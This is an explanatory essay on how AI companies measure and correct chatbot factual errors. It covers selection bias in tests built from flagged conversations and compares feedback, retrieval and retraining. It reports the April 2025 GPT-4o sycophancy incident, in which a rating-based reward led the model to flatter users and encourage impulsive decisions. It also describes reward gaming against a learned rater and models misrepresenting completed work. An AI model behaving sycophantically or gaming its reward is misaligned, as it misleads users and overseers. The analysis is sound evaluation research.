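In 2023, OpenAI tested GPT-4 using answers that people had flagged as not factual. It reviewed the answers and, where possible, produced a factual version of each to compare new answers with.

Its recent tests use ChatGPT conversations that users flagged as containing factual errors, with identifying details removed. On such prompts, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's. Its full answers were only 18% less likely to contain any error, because an answer with several false claims still counts as wrong after the model corrects one of them. For example, suppose each answer contains 20 claims, and 8% of claims are false, independently of one another. Reducing that by 33%, to about 5.4%, changes the share of answers with at least one error from 81% to 67%:

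$$1-(1-0.08)^{20}\approx 0.81 \qquad 1-(1-0.054)^{20}\approx 0.67$$

That is a drop of about 18%. These numbers are invented, and real errors tend to cluster in the same answers, but the example shows how a model can improve considerably and still get most answers on such a test partly wrong.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports whether a new answer contains any error and, separately, whether it repeats the error the user flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same two measures, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, keeps the test.

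| New model | Compared with | Any error | The flagged error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | 18% fewer answers with an error | No figure in the announcement |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | "Slightly fewer" errors | Repeated "significantly less often" |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | "Substantially fewer" errors | "Significantly less likely" to repeat it |

The GPT-5.6 results show why both measures are useful. If a user flags one wrong expansion of "PGGB" and the next model gives a different wrong one, the answer is still wrong, but a company that reported only repeated errors would count this as a success.

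Shorter answers can also improve the score. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 1,764 characters, compared with 2,313 for GPT-5.5. If its answers in the flagged conversations were also shorter, they had fewer claims to get wrong. In the example above, cutting an answer from 20 claims to 15 would reduce the chance of an error from 81% to 71%, even if 8% of claims were still false. OpenAI adjusts its HealthBench scores for length but mentions no such adjustment for the flagged conversations.

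A model can also avoid errors by declining to answer, so a fair test should count unhelpful answers too. Counting errors still discourages guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* calls for the main benchmarks to count errors too, because adding a few separate tests won't be enough.

### How selection can look like progress

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and has a 30% chance of getting each one wrong. It makes about 300 errors, and the company keeps those 300 questions as a test. If the unchanged chatbot answers them again, it will get about 90 wrong, so it will appear to have eliminated 70% of its errors.

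The effect is weaker when some errors persist. If the model always got 150 of the 300 questions wrong and had a 30% chance of error on each of the others, it would make 195 errors on the second attempt, an apparent improvement of 35%.

To avoid this mistake, the company has to run the old model again too. If the new model gets 60 of the 300 questions wrong and the old one gets 90 wrong on its second attempt, the new model has made a third fewer errors. Comparing its 60 errors with the original 300 would give a reduction of 80%.

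Even then, the test can favour the new model. Suppose two models each get 5% of all questions wrong, each model always misses the same questions, and half the questions that one misses are also missed by the other. On a test made from the old model's errors, the old model fails every question and the new one fails half. The new model appears to make half as many errors, though the two are equally accurate overall. A test made from the new model's errors would give the opposite result.

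OpenAI discloses some of what a reader needs to judge this. It says that the conversations come from users of earlier models and are especially likely to produce errors, and it warns against treating the results as error rates in everyday use. It also takes its comparison scores from recent versions of the older models, which implies that it reran them and avoided the simplest form of the mistake. But in its descriptions of the test, OpenAI doesn't identify which models produced the flagged answers, so the new models may still have had an advantage. It also doesn't say whether anyone confirmed that the flagged claims were false.

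A random sample of conversations would avoid the bias. OpenAI already uses one to predict other kinds of behaviour. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took random text-only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used this way. It had both GPT-5.5 and the new model write a new final answer to each conversation, then labelled the answers automatically. Compared with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol was about 30% less likely to misrepresent whether it had completed its work and 10% less likely to conceal uncertainty.

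OpenAI also dismissed some increases in this simulation as low-risk, noting that fabricated facts were very rare and that its automatic judge for them was imprecise. This suggests the measured rate of fabricated facts may have risen, even though the model did better on the flagged conversations. Both results could be right, because a model can improve on known problems without becoming more accurate elsewhere.

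Outsiders could run a rougher version of this test on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. OpenAI found that rates of undesirable behaviour in WildChat were usually within a factor of about 11 of the rates in its private data. That is close enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones, but far too imprecise to detect a 33% improvement.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports results from an "internal hallucination benchmark", which is easy to confuse with the test on flagged conversations. Astra's rate was 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark appears to measure false claims that a model makes about its own abilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that the two rates changed to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and later changed back. Two Stanford researchers also pointed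 out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many items the benchmark contained. A rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points with 100 items, and about 0.4 with 10,000.

### When ratings become a reward

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic. The company described the causes a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

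To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good answers. The model then answers more prompts, and OpenAI scores those answers using several reward signals. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

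A simple example shows how this can happen. A user asks a question based on a false belief, and the model can either correct the user or agree. The signal for correctness isn't certain which answer is right, so it gives the correction 0.6 and the agreement 0.4. Users approve of 30% of such corrections and 90% of such agreements. If user ratings have weight *w* and the correctness signal has the rest, the total rewards are

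$$\text{correction: } 0.6(1-w)+0.3w \qquad \text{agreement: } 0.4(1-w)+0.9w$$

The answer that agrees with the user gets the higher reward once *w*, the weight on user ratings, exceeds 25%. If the correctness signal were certain and scored the correct answer 1 and the other 0, *w* would have to exceed 62.5%. Rewarding user approval therefore harms accuracy most on questions where the company's other checks are weakest.

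OpenAI didn't catch the problem in its tests before the launch. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. But the company judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, so they probably had the same bias as the new reward signal. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, mostly because of its tone. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results from users.

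OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

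OpenAI said user feedback likely played a role, but it published no experiment that isolated the effect and didn't report whether the model made more factual errors. A sycophantic model makes a factual error when it agrees with a false belief, but usually not when it praises someone excessively. The case is therefore better evidence that ratings can make a model sycophantic than that they make it less accurate.

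Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat problems such as hallucination as possible reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress.

Liu and colleagues also got mixed results when they trained models on user approval. They used conversations in which users had praised or criticised an answer to train two small open models, Vicuna and Mistral, to favour the kinds of answers users had praised. Mistral's scores rose, in one case only slightly. Vicuna hardly changed on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, and got worse on WildBench, which contains longer and more complex requests. Some of the praise was also a poor guide to quality, because users had given it when a model complied with a request it should have refused.

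### Would bridged ratings have helped?

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes training AI note writers on community ratings. An AI company could train a chatbot in a similar way. Several people with different views would rate each answer, and the bridged score would replace the user's own thumbs-up as the reward.

This could have reduced some of GPT-4o's sycophancy. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory may like an answer that supports it, but people who don't share the belief would probably object. In the earlier example with eight raters, a note that only one camp liked scored 0.20, half of what it needed. Much of the protection would come from asking other people, with or without bridging, because a stranger has little reason to enjoy praise for somebody else's business plan.

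Bridging wouldn't stop the model from learning habits that almost everyone likes. If all eight raters approved of an answer because it was warm and confident, it would score

$$\frac{8(0.7)}{8.15}\approx 0.69$$

That is well above the 0.44 for a note that three quarters of each camp found helpful. But a correct answer that one camp rejects would get a low reward, so the model might learn to be vague about disputed facts.

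The company would do better to ask raters to look for evidence and then judge whether a particular claim is true. Bridging could then help detect partisan judgments. But when raters disagree about a factual question, the company should base the reward on the evidence, even if one side remains unconvinced.

A panel could not rate every answer produced in training. Resnick and colleagues paid $1 per rating for judgments that included a search. At that price, 15 ratings for each of 10,000 answers would cost $150,000. The company could use those ratings to train a second model that predicts the panel's verdict on other answers. But the chatbot might then learn to write answers that the second model rates higher than the panel would, so people would have to keep rating new ones. A vetted panel's ratings would at least be harder to poison than open feedback.

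### Using feedback to repair an answer

A reply such as "No, the deadline was in May" gives a model much more information than a thumbs-down. Two studies reached different conclusions about how useful such replies are.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to questions where users had complained about the original answer, one using the complaint and one from the question alone. On one dataset, an automatic judge chose the answer that used the complaint in only 48% of direct comparisons, even when the judge was given the complaint. When it wasn't, the figure fell to 19%.

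They then trained Vicuna and Mistral on 20,000 of these rewritten answers at a time. Using the complaints improved scores on MT-Bench in three of four comparisons but lowered them on WildBench in all four. In the worst case, Mistral's WildBench score fell from 51.7 to 31.8.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* attributes much of the disappointing evidence to the judges. The researchers had a model plant errors in answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic. The errors included reversing cause and effect, swapping one name for another, and deleting a crucial detail. A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the answers with and without feedback. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

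| Share of problems repaired | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |

Vague feedback helped too. On a smaller set of planted errors, the large model fixed 86.3% without feedback, 89.7% when told only that something was wrong, and 92.8% when told what the problem was.

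The researchers then looked at cases where only the answer written with feedback had solved the problem. For real complaints, an AI judge preferred that answer 34% of the time when the large model had written both answers, and 54% of the time when the small model had. The judge seemed to give too much weight to style. It also did worse on problems that the large model couldn't solve without help, which suggests that models have trouble recognising the same errors they have trouble fixing. A company that relied on such a judge could discard the corrections it needed most.

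### What the repair rates measure

The results for real complaints are less certain than those for planted errors. When people checked a sample of the AI judge's verdicts on whether a model had dealt with a complaint, their agreement with the judge was weak, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. For example, if a person and an AI judge each called 80% of answers repaired, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they actually agreed about 76% of the time.

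A bigger problem for fact-checking is that the judge assessed whether the new answer had addressed the complaint, and real users can be wrong. If a user insists that a correct date is false and the model changes it, the judge may record a successful repair. Some of the rise from 70% to 89% could therefore come from the model complying with users rather than from greater accuracy. The planted errors avoid this problem, but the model that planted them also wrote the feedback, so it had exact information about what was wrong, which few users have.

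Many valid complaints also apply only to the person who made them. A user might ask for a pasta recipe and later explain that it has to be vegan. A model classified 47.9% of the real complaints as containing something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of these classifications.

Out of 100 complaints, then, about 48 would be relevant to other users. Feedback would help the large model deal with roughly 9 more of those, and the small model with 13 more. The large model gains less because it can already find most problems itself.

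This sorting may also partly explain why the studies conflict. Liu and colleagues describe no such filter, and a model trained on unfiltered complaints could learn, for example, to make every pasta recipe vegan. They suggest that learning to guess at unstated wishes may have made their models worse at following the clear instructions in WildBench. So a complaint can help fix one person's answer but do harm if the model applies it to everyone's. An AI model also scored both benchmarks, and any bias in its scoring may have made the results look even worse.

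The second study repaired answers but didn't train any model on the results. It predicts that feedback would also help in training, but didn't test this.

### Why one fact is hard to change

If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, it is more efficient for the company to correct the model once than to fix the answer in each conversation. But a language model doesn't store facts as separate entries that someone can edit. It converts a question into numbers and combines them with billions of learned numbers, called parameters, many of which also affect answers to other questions.

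A simple example is a model with two parameters. It describes each question by two numbers, multiplies each number by one parameter and adds the results. The higher the total, the more likely it is to answer yes. It represents "Do voters need a mask in March?" as (1, 0), the similar question about November as (0.8, 0.6), and "Do voters need photo identification?" as (0, 1). The right answer for March is yes, but the total for that question has to rise by 1 for the model to give it.

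| Change to the two parameters | Mask in March | Mask in November | Photo identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and 0 | +1 | +0.8 | 0 |
| +1 and −1.33 | +1 | 0 | −1.33 |

The smallest change that fixes the March answer also pushes the November answer towards an incorrect yes. The second change doesn't affect the November answer, but it has to be larger and it shifts the answer about identification. A real model has far more parameters, so developers have more ways to avoid side effects, but they also have far more facts to protect.

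A correction can also be too narrow. After training on the sentence "Masks are compulsory in March", a model may correctly answer whether masks are compulsory in March but fail to mention them when someone asks what to bring to the polling station. Training on more varied examples makes the correction apply more widely, but it can also lead the model to say wrongly that masks are compulsory in November. The next model may lack the correction if the company trains it from scratch on text that still contains the error.

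### Looking up a correction instead

The alternative, called retrieval, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and has the chatbot look up approved corrections in a database before it answers. People can inspect a stored correction, link it to a source or delete it, none of which is easy once a fact is part of the parameters.

Searching also means the model doesn't have to read thousands of irrelevant corrections. OpenAI introduced a similar method for software tools with GPT-5.4, which can look up a tool's description when needed. In a test on 250 tasks, this used 47% fewer tokens than supplying all the descriptions beforehand, with the same accuracy.

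Retrieval works only if the search finds the right correction and the model follows it. If the search succeeds 90% of the time and the model then uses the correction properly 95% of the time, about 86% of the affected answers will be right. In the other cases, the old error can return, because the model itself hasn't changed.

| Method | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | A general habit that needs a quick fix | It can't hold thousands of separate corrections |
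| Restore an earlier model | A bad update, as with GPT-4o | It also removes improvements |
| Look up a correction | A specific claim, particularly one that may change | It fails if the search misses or the model ignores the correction |
| Train the model further | A pattern of errors across many questions | It can change other answers in ways that are hard to predict |

Retrieval is probably the best way to correct a wrong election rule or a withdrawn drug recommendation. Training makes more sense when reports reveal a broader weakness, such as a tendency to invent book titles. Retrieval could correct the titles people had reported, but training might also teach the model not to invent others.

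### Measuring whether corrections work

A company could test the effect of corrections by delaying some of them at random. Suppose it has 400 false claims confirmed by reviewers, and it corrects 200 now and the other 200 a month later. Before making the second set of corrections, it asks the model about all 400 claims in new wording. If the model repeats 20% of the corrected errors and 60% of the uncorrected ones, the corrections have reduced repetition by 40 percentage points. Without the uncorrected group, the company would see only a drop from 100% to 20%, and could credit the corrections with all 80 points when half of that drop would have happened anyway.

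This comparison deals with the selection problem because both groups consist of reported errors. Delaying corrections to dangerous advice would be wrong, so the company should limit the experiment to claims that are unlikely to hurt anyone. It would also need to test closely related facts and a random sample of ordinary questions, in case fixing the reported errors had created new ones.

To test whether training on corrections makes a model more accurate in general, the company would need two copies of it. It could train one on verified corrections and the other on an equal amount of ordinary material, then compare their accuracy on questions that no user had reported.
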